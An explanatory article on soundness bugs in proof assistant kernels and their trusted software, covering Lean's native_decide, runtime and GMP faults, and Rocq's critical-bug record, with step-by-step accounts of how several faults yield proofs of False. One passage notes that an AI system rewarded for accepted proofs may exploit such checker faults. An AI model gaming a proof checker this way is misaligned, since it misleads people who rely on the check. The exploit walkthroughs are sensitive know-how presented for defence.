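# Soundness Bugs in Proof Assistant Kernels and Formally Verified Toolchains

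## Proof assistants, their kernels and what a soundness bug is

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step. Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light are among the best known. Each contains a kernel, a comparatively small piece of code that alone determines whether a proof is accepted. The rest of the program, including the editor and the automation that searches for proofs, helps produce proofs that the kernel will accept. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a statement that does not follow from the rules and axioms of its logic.

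The technique is nearly sixty years old. Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's developers, writes in *Why not just use Lean?* (2026) that N. G. de Bruijn's AUTOMATH had most of the necessary ingredients in 1968, and that by 1977 Jutting had used it to build the complex numbers from pure logic. Progress after that was slow and laborious. Adams (2016) reports in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took around twenty person-years and was finished in 2014.

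AI has removed most of that effort, and much more now depends on the checking. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated mathematics that included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which optimisation problems are hard even to approximate. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the released proofs so far, so readers had little reason to believe this one besides the Lean check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counts 722 papers in the release, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers, none of which had any Lean code. The same post describes Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines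 of Lean, more than anyone is going to read. Compiling it took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Software also relies on such checks. Paulson (2025) reports in *50 years of proof assistants* that it took 260,000 lines of Isabelle to verify the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that Amazon announced in December 2025 for its cloud servers. The proofs cover the confidentiality and integrity of the isolation the program provides.

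### From the user's text to the kernel

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, contains a theorem small enough to follow all the way down, given here in slightly different notation:

```
def plusOne (x : Nat) : Nat := x + 1

theorem plusOne_is_next (n : Nat) : plusOne n = Nat.succ n := rfl
```

The first line defines a function that adds one to a natural number. The second contains the claim that for every natural number n, `plusOne n` equals the successor of n, the next number after it. The proof, which follows the last `:=`, is the single word `rfl`, for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself.

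Lean first parses this text into a syntax tree. The elaborator then takes over, the untrusted front end that turns what a user writes into the full proof the kernel reads. It has a good deal to fill in even here: that the equality is one between natural numbers, that `+` means addition of natural numbers, and which object `rfl` is about. Its output looks roughly like this:

```
statement:   ∀ (n : Nat), @Eq Nat (plusOne n) (Nat.succ n)
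proof:       fun (n : Nat) => @rfl Nat (plusOne n)
```

Lean and Rocq treat a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type, much as 3 is a term of type `Nat`. A proof that a claim holds for every number n is a function that takes n and returns a proof of the claim for that n. To check a proof, the kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the type the user declared.

The kernel first checks that the theorem's name is new, that its statement is a type, and that the statement contains no loose variables. It then infers the type of the proof. Reflexivity applied to `plusOne n` proves that `plusOne n` equals `plusOne n`, which is not literally what the user claimed, so the kernel computes to check whether the two statements match. It replaces `plusOne` with its definition, substitutes n for x to get `n + 1`, and applies the definition of addition, under which `n + 1` is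 the successor of n. The two types now agree, so the kernel adds the theorem to the environment, Lean's table of accepted declarations. If the user had claimed that `plusOne n` equals n, the kernel would have compared the successor of n with n, found no match and rejected the proof.

Most proofs are longer, and users build them with tactics, which are programs that search for all or part of a proof. A tactic can be complicated and buggy without compromising soundness, because it only proposes a term for the kernel to check. The same is true of metaprograms in general, meaning code inside a proof file that builds proofs or definitions and can pass them directly to the kernel. However, the elaborator determines which formal statement the user's text becomes, and the kernel cannot check whether that statement is what the user meant.

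### Inductive types, universes and definitional equality

Rocq and Lean both use a dependent type theory, a logic in which types can depend on values. Three of its concepts come up repeatedly in accounts of kernel bugs.

An inductive type is a type that the user defines by listing the ways to build its elements. The natural numbers need two:

```
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ : Nat -> Nat
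```

Lean declares the natural numbers as a type, `Nat`, in which every number is either zero or the successor of another, so two is `succ (succ zero)`. Lean's kernel uses this declaration to generate a recursor, which is the rule for defining functions and proving facts by recursion over the type. For `Nat`, the recursor is ordinary induction, which covers zero and the step from n to its successor. The kernel must also reject bad declarations, such as a type whose constructor takes as input a function whose own inputs come from the type being defined, because such types can lead to paradoxes.

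Recursive functions pose a related danger. The definition `y : Nat := y` never produces a number. If `Nat` were replaced with `False`, the statement that has no proof, the same circular definition would prove a contradiction. Lean's elaborator translates recursive definitions into uses of recursors, so the kernel needs no separate termination test, as the Lean Language Reference explains in *Elaboration and Compilation*. Rocq's kernel does contain such a test, called the guard checker.

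A universe is a level in the hierarchy of types. In Lean, the number 3 has type `Nat`, `Nat` has type `Type`, `Type` has type `Type 1`, and so on without end. Statements have their own universe, `Prop`, at the bottom. The hierarchy exists because a type of all types that contained itself would lead to a contradiction, as Russell's set of all sets that do not contain themselves does. Levels may include variables, so the kernel must decide, for example, whether the larger of u and v is at most u + 1 for every choice of u and v. A wrong answer could let the kernel accept a type at a level below its own.

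Definitional equality is the kernel's test of whether two expressions, including types, are the same after computation. This test settled `plusOne`. The Lean Language Reference's *The Type System* defines a function `LengthList` that takes a number n and returns the type of lists with exactly n entries. To check that a list of two words has type `LengthList String 2`, the kernel has to run the function. Paulson points out that T(N+1) and T(1+N) are different types in such systems, although N+1 = 1+N is an easy theorem. In Lean, this is because addition computes by recursion on its second argument, which is unknown in 1+N. He also considers the test a heavy computational burden. In Lean the test is not even transitive, so A can match B and B match C while A fails to match C. The Lean Language Reference calls such cases exceedingly rare and holds that they do not affect soundness. That seems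 right, because the danger to soundness is that the test declares two different things equal, while a missed equality only makes the kernel reject a good proof.

Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light use higher-order logic, which is older and simpler. It has no dependent types and therefore no universe levels, so there is less for a kernel to implement incorrectly.

### Two designs for keeping the trusted part small

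In 1972, complete proofs in Stanford LCF, Robin Milner's first proof assistant, filled the memory of a computer that could address little more than a megabyte. Milner designed its successor, Edinburgh LCF, to save memory by keeping theorems and discarding their proofs.

The programming language makes this safe. Milner's team designed ML for the purpose, and its type checker ensures that only the kernel's code can create values of the type `thm`, for theorem. The kernel provides a few axioms as theorems, plus one function for each rule of inference. The function for modus ponens, for instance, takes a theorem "A implies B" and a theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B". Users can write any program on top of these functions, and any value of type `thm` it produces must come from a chain of legitimate inferences. HOL Light and Isabelle both follow this design, known as the LCF approach. The guarantee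 depends on the correctness of the kernel and the language's type system, and the user gets no certificate to check independently.

The other design follows the de Bruijn criterion, which requires a proof assistant to store each proof in full, in a form simple enough for a small independent program to check. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, says its main attraction is that someone who completely distrusts the supplied proof can write the checker. Rocq and Lean work this way. In Lean, the term `fun (n : Nat) => @rfl Nat (plusOne n)` is a stored proof that any program implementing Lean's rules can check. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, bases a theory of trust on independent checking. He argues that a formal proof is too long to read, but a simple checker may be no longer than a journal article, and a reader who understands the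 checker has a reason to believe what it accepts. This only works if the checker is simple. Pollack repeats J Moore's remark that the source code of the early prover NQTHM was for years longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs.

Supporters of the two designs still disagree. Paulson thinks it absurd to store tens of megabytes of proof terms that the logic treats as interchangeable, when an abstract data type makes them unnecessary. This is a fair point for a user who trusts the system they are using. It is weaker for someone who receives a proof from a stranger or an AI, because exporting the stored proof is the only way to stop trusting the parts of Lean outside the kernel, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*. Some systems combine the two designs. Adams classes Rocq's kernel as LCF-style even though Rocq can write out proofs for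 a separate checker, and he describes adapted versions of LCF-style systems that record their inferences so that another program can replay them.

Both designs still depend on correct code. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out that a wrong inference function breaks an LCF kernel, and a wrong certificate checker breaks a system that stores proofs. Inconsistent axioms make both kinds of system unsound.

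### Inconsistent logic, faulty kernel, wrong statement

A logic is inconsistent if its rules and axioms allow a proof of `False`. One such proof is enough to prove everything. Suppose that some statement A has been shown both true and false, and let P be any statement at all:

1. A is true, so "A or P" is true.
2. A is false, so the true part of "A or P" must be P.

In Lean the same thing happens through the recursor for `False`, an inductive type with no constructors. To prove P from `False`, a proof must handle each constructor, and since there are none, P follows immediately. Anyone with a proof of `False` can therefore prove both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation in one more line each. This is why people who hunt for soundness bugs try to derive `False`. A proof of `False` does not invalidate theorems whose proofs don't rely on the bug, but maintainers have to check whether their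 proofs do.

If a logic is inconsistent, the mistake is in its rules, and even a perfect implementation would reproduce it. Logicians guard against this with relative consistency proofs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites Carneiro's earlier result that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when extended with any finite number of very large infinities called inaccessible cardinals, an assumption few mathematicians would worry about.

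A faulty implementation is a kernel that departs from a consistent logic, typically because the code omits a check that the rules require. A consistency proof for the logic gives little protection against such faults, as Lean shows. Carneiro knew of no soundness bug reported against the Lean 3 kernel in its entire release history. The developers of Lean 4 extended the kernel, largely for speed, with features such as built-in arithmetic on large numbers. These extensions introduced soundness bugs, and some also changed the logic enough that the old consistency proof no longer applied directly.

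Under the definition above, only the faulty implementation counts as a soundness bug, since every statement can be proved in an inconsistent logic. Usage is often looser, and Adams calls the same four Coq bugs both "logical inconsistencies" and "soundness flaws". When a kernel accepts a proof of `False`, it can take some work to establish whether the rules or the code were at fault.

The remaining failure involves no error by the checker at all: a correct proof of the wrong statement. Xena gives an example that compiles without complaint, shown here with the names changed:

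```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and the two sides are equal when x, y and z are all zero and k is 3. The mistake is fairly harmless, since no proof of the statement will ever pass a sound kernel. Adding a condition that no numbers satisfy would do more damage. The statement would then be true only because it applied to no numbers, and a one-line proof of it would pass every check.

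Pollack distinguishes the formal question of whether a file contains a valid derivation, which a machine can answer, from the informal question of whether the derived formula means what its author claims. A person has to answer the second question by reading the statement, its assumptions and every definition they depend on, but not the proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, makes the same distinction, explaining that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that the statement is the intended one.

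The reading can be short, as with Fermat, or very long. Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the list of basic building blocks for all finite symmetry groups. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the blog's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The author thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. Presumably, a mistake in one of the groups would most likely have made the statement false, but this argument works only if the kernel is sound.

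## Listing the software and hardware a checked proof depends on

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must work correctly for the checked result to be reliable. The idea comes from computer security, and *QED at Large* (2020) credits it to Rushby, who argued in 1981 that the security of a whole system can rest on a subset of its components, provided those components behave as expected. For proof assistants, *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) separates the trusted theory, meaning the logic, from the trusted code that implements it. The list of trusted software and hardware starts with the program that accepted the proof. It also includes any software that program calls while it runs, the tools that translated its source into machine code, and the machine it ran on.

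A theorem from October 2026 makes a good example, because its author proved it in Lean twice, each time with a different trusted base. Laderman showed in 1976 how to multiply two 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications instead of the schoolbook 27. Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, proves that 22 are not enough when the entries are 0s and 1s and the arithmetic is modulo 2. (This applies to bilinear algorithms, the standard kind, which multiply sums of entries of one matrix by sums of entries of the other.) The proof is a huge search through cases. Untrusted programs produce certificates that each case fails, and checkers written in Lean, which Tomar proved sound, verify the certificates. In one version of the proof, Lean runs the largest checks as compiled code. In the other, the kernel evaluates every check itself. Even this kernel-only version depends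 on all of the following:

- the Lean kernel, the C++ program that accepted the proof
- a library for arithmetic on large numbers, usually GMP (the GNU Multiple Precision library), which the kernel calls when a proof computes with numerals
- Lean's runtime, which manages memory for the kernel and for every program written in Lean
- the compiler that turned the source code of all three into machine code
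- the operating system, which loads the files and hands out memory
- the processor and memory chips

According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, someone who uses an independent checker needs to trust only that checker's source code. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) holds that reliability ultimately depends on the whole computing environment, down to the hardware. This broader view seems right for a sceptic, since several recent faults were in layers that Lean's answer leaves out.

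The kernel is a small part of what a checked proof depends on. A complete checker for Lean fits in fewer than 5,000 lines, and *Stateless HOL* (2011) reports that HOL Light's kernel file has 669 lines, 394 of which are neither blank nor comments. The Linux kernel and LLVM, the compiler framework that Lean uses by default, each have millions of lines. Nobody can read that much code, but many people test it by using it. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) makes this argument for OCaml's code generator, which the paper considers better tested than one that serves only a few verification projects. However, everyday use does little to test inputs that ordinary programs never produce, such as a number several gigabytes long. Most of the faults found beneath Lean's kernel in 2026 involve inputs like that.

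### Failures beneath the kernel

In Lean's logic, the numeral 1,000,000 stands for a million nested successors. Carneiro explains that the Lean 4 kernel instead stores numerals as ordinary large integers and replaces functions such as multiplication with native code. If that code returns a wrong product, the kernel can accept a false equation. Lean's portable Linux releases came with version 6.1.2 of the GMP arithmetic library until August 2026. That month, *Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) announced that Lean would require GMP 6.3.0 or newer (fix #14833) because bugs in earlier versions can make Lean produce incorrect results in corner cases. GMP's list of bugs fixed in 6.3 includes a possible integer overflow when the library compares huge numbers.

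The Lean developers did not report a proof of `False` based on the GMP faults. As a second precaution in the same release, they limited numerals in the kernel to 128 megabytes by default (#14849), partly to keep the arithmetic within a well-exercised range. Some copies of Lean use its own big-number code instead of GMP. In *GMP in Lean 4* (Penciak 2023), the developer Gabriel Ebner said this was the case on Windows and on Macs with Apple's own processors. Two people running the same version of the kernel can therefore have different trusted bases.

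The fault in Lean's memory management was more serious because it could allow a proof of `False`. Lean keeps a count of the references to each object in memory and frees the object when none remain. The count had 32 bits, and a specially constructed input could create enough references to one object to overflow it. The runtime could then free the object while the kernel was still using it, and once other data filled that memory, the kernel would read that data instead. The attack needed at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. This is consistent with a signed 32-bit count, which overflows at about 2.1 billion references, since these take up about 17 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

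Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the fault, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Since the repair (#14838), the runtime freezes any object whose count overflows and never frees it, which wastes some memory but is safe. Ordinary source code does not trigger the overflow, so the fault matters mainly to someone checking a stranger's proof. The fault is unrelated to Lean's logic, so even a kernel that implemented every rule correctly would have been vulnerable on the same runtime. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a different runtime bug, which tests of a verified compression library had already exposed that spring.

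There is less evidence about the lower layers. GMP's developers write that most problems with the library now come from the compiler, which suggests that compiler faults reach the arithmetic that kernels use. Lean 4.34.0 fixed a fault in Lean's interaction with the operating system, where a full disk could leave a silently truncated file of checked declarations (#14204). Such a file is more likely to make a later check fail than to make a false proof pass.

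There seems to be no well-known case of an operating system or processor fault producing a false theorem. Repeating the check, ideally on another machine, is an easy way to guard against random hardware errors. Tomar's kernel-only proof has 14.2 million modules, too many to repeat casually, so Tomar regenerated and replayed 6,433 of them without a failure.

### Trusting compiled code with native_decide

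The other version of Tomar's proof depends on a longer list of software and hardware. Many mathematical claims can be settled by a finite computation with a yes-or-no answer. With Lean's `decide` tactic, the kernel evaluates the computation by the rules of the logic until it reaches `true`. According to Lean's documentation, the `native_decide` tactic compiles the computation to machine code, runs it and, if the result is `true`, adds an axiom asserting that result. The kernel does not check the axiom. For Tomar's checkers, compiled evaluation was 100 to 1,000 times faster than kernel evaluation.

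In exchange, the user has to trust more code, which Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists as Lean's compiler, its runtime, the code generation backend and any outside code that the program links in. The kernel-only inventory already includes the runtime, but a native computation may also call functions that the kernel never uses. Library authors can also pair a logical definition with a faster implementation. The *Lean Language Reference* warns that every such pair becomes part of the trusted base, because native evaluation uses the fast version while the kernel uses the definition. If the two disagree, a user can prove both answers and so derive a contradiction.

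Trail of Bits, a security firm, reported such a disagreement in September 2026, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The fault was in a low-level function that cuts a slice out of a string, and the false proof used it as follows:

1. Take a non-empty string and ask for a one-byte slice at an astronomically large position.
2. By the logical definition, the slice is the empty string, and Lean's ordinary evaluation proves this.
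3. The compiled code returns the entire original string, and `native_decide` records this result as an axiom.
4. The empty string therefore equals a non-empty one. This is a contradiction, so Fermat's Last Theorem follows, as would its negation.

Lean's editor showed its usual check marks next to the result. The kernel had worked correctly, given the axioms it had. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits found it while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. The Lean developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

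A user who asked for the theorem's axioms would have seen the problem. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For the false proof it gives:

```
propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1
```

The first three are the standard axioms of Lean's logic. The fourth comes from a native computation, as `_native` in its name indicates. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced in February that Lean would add a separate axiom for each native computation, and that users could click on the axiom's name to find the tactic responsible. Older proofs instead list the general axioms `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`, no matter how many native computations they contain.

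The change also makes such proofs easier to re-check. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) describes a formal proof under the old scheme, in which Lean runs 25 checkers outside the kernel. External checkers such as lean4lean do not support running checkers this way, so they could re-check the rest of the proof only if the proof recorded the 25 results as axioms. With separate axioms, another checker can verify everything except the computations.

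Some projects ban native evaluation so that their proofs do not depend on it. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, does not accept it. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) enforces its ban by automatically rejecting any theorem whose axiom list goes beyond the standard three.

An axiom list shows that a proof relies on compiled code, but not whether the right code ran. The list for Tomar's compiled version contains 4,381,047 extra axioms. Lean finds compiled checkers by name and does not test whether the library was built from the current definitions. Tomar compiled a toy checker, changed its definition, kept the old library and obtained a proof of `False` that Lean accepted. To prevent this in the real proof, Tomar recorded a cryptographic hash of the library with every batch of checks. Tomar also re-ran 382 batches in Lean's interpreter,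 which does not use the library, and each gave the same result as before.

The kernel-only version needs none of these precautions, because its list contains only the three standard axioms. It took about 530,000 processor-hours, surprisingly close to the compiled version's 478,000 given the difference in speed. Part of the explanation is mathematical. The largest enumeration, with 740 billion nodes, was too big for the kernel, so Tomar found an argument that replaced it with enumerations a tenth the size, but other authors may not find such a shortcut.

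A clean axiom list doesn't cover the software and hardware that the kernel depends on. The reference-count overflow and the faults in GMP would not have appeared in it, because the list doesn't include the assumption that the kernel's arithmetic and memory management work.

### The same choice in Rocq and Isabelle

According to Monniaux and Boulmé, all logical reasoning in Rocq relies on the kernel and some driver routines around it. The kernel is written in OCaml, so a checked proof also depends on the OCaml compiler and runtime, the operating system, and the hardware. Open Hub's *languages summary* counts about 243,000 lines of OCaml in the whole system, but this includes tactics and other tools whose output the kernel checks.

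Rocq's kernel is slow at evaluating expressions, so its developers added two faster evaluators. `vm_compute` runs code on a virtual machine, and `native_compute` compiles it to machine code. Both are complicated and have had critical bugs. Users trade trust for speed, as in Lean, but this is harder to see from outside because the evaluators are part of the kernel and using them adds no axiom. Searching a proof for the two commands is not conclusive either. Monniaux and Boulmé found a few direct calls to `vm_compute` and none to `native_compute` in the proof of CompCert, a verified C compiler, but tactics may call either one indirectly.

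Isabelle/HOL can likewise export an expression to ML, run it as a program and accept the result as a theorem. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) says that the Kepler project used this feature. Tomar cites the Kepler proof and the Coq proof of the four colour theorem as precedents, so two of the best-known formal proofs depend on compiled evaluation.

Isabelle and HOL Light also rely on the programming languages they are written in to prevent forged theorems. In HOL Light this protection could fail, because OCaml allowed programs to overwrite the characters of a string. *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (2018) notes that a user could therefore replace `T`, HOL Light's name for true, with `F`. A theorem would then state something other than what the kernel had proved, and the kernel could not prevent this, however carefully its 394 lines were written. Makarius, an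 Isabelle developer, wrote on the Isabelle mailing list that no prover of this design had ever been 100% correct.

### What a second checker replaces and what it shares

Running a second checker protects against a fault in one of the inventory's layers only if that checker does not use the same layer. The tools available for Lean differ quite sharply in this respect.

The tool lean4checker passes stored proofs through the official kernel again. This catches declarations that bypassed the kernel the first time, but it replaces nothing in the inventory. The external checker lean4lean replaces the kernel's checking code, but it is written in Lean, so it still runs on Lean's runtime. It also uses the official kernel's data structure for expressions. Agreement between the two would be weak evidence against a fault like the reference-count overflow. Another external checker, nanoda, is written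 in Rust and does not use Lean's runtime, so that overflow did not affect it. Similarly, any kernel that does not depend on GMP would catch an error in GMP. The Rust compiler normally uses LLVM too, so nanoda and the official kernel may still share some compiler code. They also share the operating system and processor unless the user runs the second check on a different kind of machine.

By December 2026 Lean shipped with five kernels: the official one, two written in Lean (lean4lean and con-leche) and two in Rust (nanoda and con-ron). Adding one Rust kernel to the official one protects better against faults in the layers beneath the kernel than adding both of those written in Lean. None of the four additional kernels can confirm the result of a native computation, which they can only accept as an axiom or reject. Kernels with separate code can also make the same mistake in the checking itself.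 In 2026 nanoda accepted a false proof that exploited a fault in the official kernel's logic.

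## The failure record of Coq, now called Rocq

Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs in its stable releases since version 8.0. Debian's *critical-bugs.md* is the copy that comes with Coq 8.20, the last version before the program became Rocq in March 2025. It lists 56 bugs: 49 fixed, six still open, and one that the developers thought probably impossible to exploit. Most entries give the component at fault, the affected versions, the finder and an estimate of the risk. Many also record whether the bug affects coqchk, a separate program that re-checks compiled Rocq files.

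Two of the 56 bugs never reached a stable release, one affects only coqchk, and three are conflicts between the kernel's rules and axioms in the libraries, so the total is not a count of proofs of `False`. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* puts the rate of accepted proofs of `False` at one or more a year and attributes them to implementation bugs.

### What the 56 entries contain

The table groups the entries by the part of the system that failed. Some entries involve two parts, such as modules and universes, so the boundaries between groups are a matter of judgement.

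| Component | Entries | Versions affected | A long-lived example | How found, where recorded | Developers' risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, including the virtual machine and native compilation | 13 | 8.0 to 8.20 | Constructors confused, 8.1 to March 2015 | One from another bug report, one from unexplained failures | 1 "systematic", 1 medium, 6 low or needing unusual input, 5 unrated |
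| Primitive numbers and arrays | 13 | 8.1 to 8.20 | Wrong results for large shifts, 8.10 to 8.19 | One from a bug report | 4 high to critical, mostly only if a proof uses the feature; 6 lower or conditional; 3 unrated |
| Universes | 8 | 8.1 to 8.15 | Constraints lost, May 2006 to August 2019 | One while investigating another issue | 2 moderate, 1 possible inadvertently, 4 unlikely, 1 unrated |
| Modules | 8 | 7.4 to 8.20 | Restriction on inductive types ignored, 7.4 to 8.15.0 | One by running coqchk on a large library | 1 high in some files, 3 medium or moderate, 1 possible by mistake, 2 needing unusual input, 1 unrated |
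| Guard checker | 5 | 5.10 (probably) to 8.5 | Variable numbering error, probably 1994 to December 2008 | Two from other bug reports | 3 unlikely by chance, 2 unrated |
| Inductive types | 2 | 8.1 to 8.4 | Wrong elimination rule, May 2006 to January 2014 | Not recorded | Both unrated |
| Other | 7 | 7.3.1 to 8.20 | Saved files not fully checked, 8.10 to 8.18.1 | Not recorded | 5 low or unlikely, 1 dangerous only with crafted files, 1 unrated |

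Evaluation and primitive data account for nearly half of the list. Twenty-one entries involve `vm_compute` or `native_compute`, the two fast evaluators in Rocq's kernel. Neither is part of coqchk, so re-checking a file with coqchk avoids 20 of those faults. The exception is a bug in comparing primitive arrays, which also affected the ordinary evaluator and coqchk. The developers mark 28 entries as not affecting coqchk and 11 as affecting it. For the other 17, they give an unclear answer or none.

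Many of the bugs went unnoticed for years. The oldest guard-checker fault probably dates from version 5.10. Tan and Forster's *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (2025) dates the checker's first implementation to version 5.10.2 in 1994, so the fault seems to have been there from the start. Barras fixed it 14 years later. A few years without a reported bug are therefore weak evidence that a kernel has no bugs.

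The risk estimates mostly concern accidents, and a typical one is that a bug is unlikely to be activated by chance. This measure is sensible for people writing honest proofs, who would have to accidentally use a strange combination of features and then not notice the error. It is less reassuring for proofs from an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted, because the system may try inputs that no person would write.

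The developers' risk estimates can also be hard to reconcile with experience. They rate the risk as "systematic" for a bug in `native_compute`, which compared the wrong components of two function types from version 8.5 to 8.16.0. But the bug only affected copies of Coq built with native compilation enabled, so few users may have been exposed to it.

The list has several gaps:

- It covers stable releases, and mentions bugs in beta versions only in a sentence written from memory.
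- A short paragraph refers to further kernel bugs that may or may not be exploitable, without giving them entries.
- It has no field for whether any existing proof relied on a bug.
- At least one entry contradicts itself: the developers date a fault in 31-bit arithmetic to version 8.5 but give the affected versions as 8.1 to 8.4.

The Debian copy also contains nothing from Rocq 9, so it misses a recent rise in the rate of soundness fixes. Rocq Prover's *Release of Rocq 9.1* (2025) lists inconsistencies from incorrect guard checking first among the changes. The Rocq Prover changelog records four such faults and another inconsistency in the module system, all fixed in that release. The Debian copy has only five guard-checker entries in total. One of the four new faults made the guard checker inconsistent with propositional extensionality, the axiom that two statements are equal if each implies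 the other. The developers had already fixed a conflict between the guard checker and this axiom in 2014.

### How a recursion that never ends proves `False`

Rocq calls a recursive definition a fixpoint. The guard checker accepts a fixpoint only if each recursive call works on a piece of the original argument. Tan and Forster use addition as an example:

```
Fixpoint add (m n : nat) : nat :=
  match m with
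  | O => n
  | S m' => add m' (S n)
  end.
```

If m is zero, the function returns n. Otherwise it subtracts one from m, adds one to n and calls itself with the results. The new first argument, `m'`, is part of the old one, `S m'`, so the recursion must reach zero.

Now consider a function that calls itself on the same argument:

```
Fixpoint inf (n : nat) : nat :=
  match n with
  | O => O
  | S _ => S (inf n)
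  end.
```

Rocq rejects this definition. If the guard checker let it through, a proof of `False` would follow quickly:

1. By definition, `inf 1` equals `S (inf 1)`, so there is a natural number that equals its own successor.
2. An easy induction proves that no natural number equals its own successor.
3. These two results contradict each other.

Programmers want to write recursions that satisfy the rule in less obvious ways. Tan and Forster give division by repeated subtraction as an example, where the recursive call is on the result of a function `minus`. The guard checker inspects the definition of `minus` to see whether the result is a piece of the original argument. If `minus` returns `O` when its first argument is zero, the checker rejects division, because that `O` is a new zero and not a piece of the original argument. If `minus` instead returns the first argument itself, which is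 also zero, the checker accepts division.

Rocq's guard checker is about 1,000 lines of OCaml. Several people have relaxed or tightened it since 1994, and it has no exact specification. So when it accepts a bad definition, there is no written rule to compare it with, and even the project to verify Rocq's kernel takes the guard checker as given.

A fault introduced in Coq 8.20 shows how a relaxation can go wrong. NVD's *CVE-2026-72703 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the missing check. It concerns a recursive function, here called f, that contains two helper functions, g and h, which call each other:

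1. The helpers have a parameter that starts out as a piece of f's argument. If they always pass it on unchanged, it is still a piece of f's argument when one of them calls f, and that call is safe.
2. To find out whether the parameter changes, the guard checker looked at calls from g to itself and from h to itself. It did not look at calls from g to h or from h to g.
3. If neither helper calls itself, there was nothing to look at, and the checker concluded that no parameter ever changes.
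4. In fact g could pass a larger value to h, and h could pass that value to f. The checker still treated it as a piece of f's original argument and accepted the call.

The function f can then run forever, producing a number equal to its own successor, as with `inf`. The proof needs no axioms or unsafe settings. `Print Assumptions`, Rocq's counterpart to Lean's `#print axioms`, lists no dependencies for it.

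A change that Hugo Herbelin made in 2024 probably introduced the fault. According to Tan and Forster, the change relaxed the guard checker to make nested recursive functions easier to write, and dealt with the same unchanging parameters. The developers fixed the fault in Rocq 9.2.0, about a year and a half after Coq 8.20 was released.

### A type with more than 256 constructors

When `vm_compute` evaluates an expression on its virtual machine, the kernel treats the result as equal to the original expression. From version 8.1 until spring 2015, the virtual machine could confuse two constructors of an inductive type if the type had more than 256 of them:

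1. A user declares a type with, say, 300 constructors. By the rules of the logic, different constructors always build different values.
2. The virtual machine identifies each constructor by a number. The limit of 256 suggests that this number had to fit into one byte, which can take 256 values. With 300 constructors, some have to share a number.
3. The user defines a function that returns "yes" for one constructor and "no" for another that has the same number. The virtual machine cannot tell the two apart, so it returns the same answer for both.
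4. The ordinary rules prove that the answers differ and the virtual machine proves that they are the same, which is a contradiction.

The code had no safeguard for types with more constructors than it could number. Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot found the bug. Its entry has no risk estimate. Few people would write 300 constructors by hand, but a program that generates definitions could easily do so.

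A similar confusion in version 8.5 affected `native_compute`, which translates Rocq definitions into OCaml. The translation had to rewrite names containing characters that OCaml does not allow. The name `α` became `__U03b1_`, which was also a legal Rocq name, so two different definitions could get the same OCaml name. The developers note that this could make `True` and `False` identical.

### A universe check that stayed off

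Rocq users can turn off universe checking, the test that stops a type from containing itself. Proofs made this way are unsafe, and `Print Assumptions` is supposed to report them. *CVE-2026-72714*, an August 2026 entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a case in which it did not. If a user turned the check off inside a module (a named group of definitions), the kernel left it off after the module was closed, and querying the setting did not reveal this.

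Any later definition could then violate the universe hierarchy, which is enough to derive Hurkens' paradox, a type-theoretic relative of Russell's paradox, and so prove `False`. `Print Assumptions` again listed no assumptions for the proof. The OSV entry lists no fix, but *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (Vasilev, 2026) tracked the bug for the Linux distribution Fedora, which closed the report in October 2026 with packages of Rocq 9.3.0.

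In two of the six open entries in the developers' list, a proof made with universe checking off can lose its warning label when it passes through a functor, a module that takes another module as input. One of these bugs has existed since version 8.6. An August 2026 advisory from the security company VulnCheck, *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*, notes that the project still listed it as unfixed. In both cases coqchk rejects the compiled file, so a clean report from `Print Assumptions` is considerably stronger evidence if coqchk has also accepted the proof.

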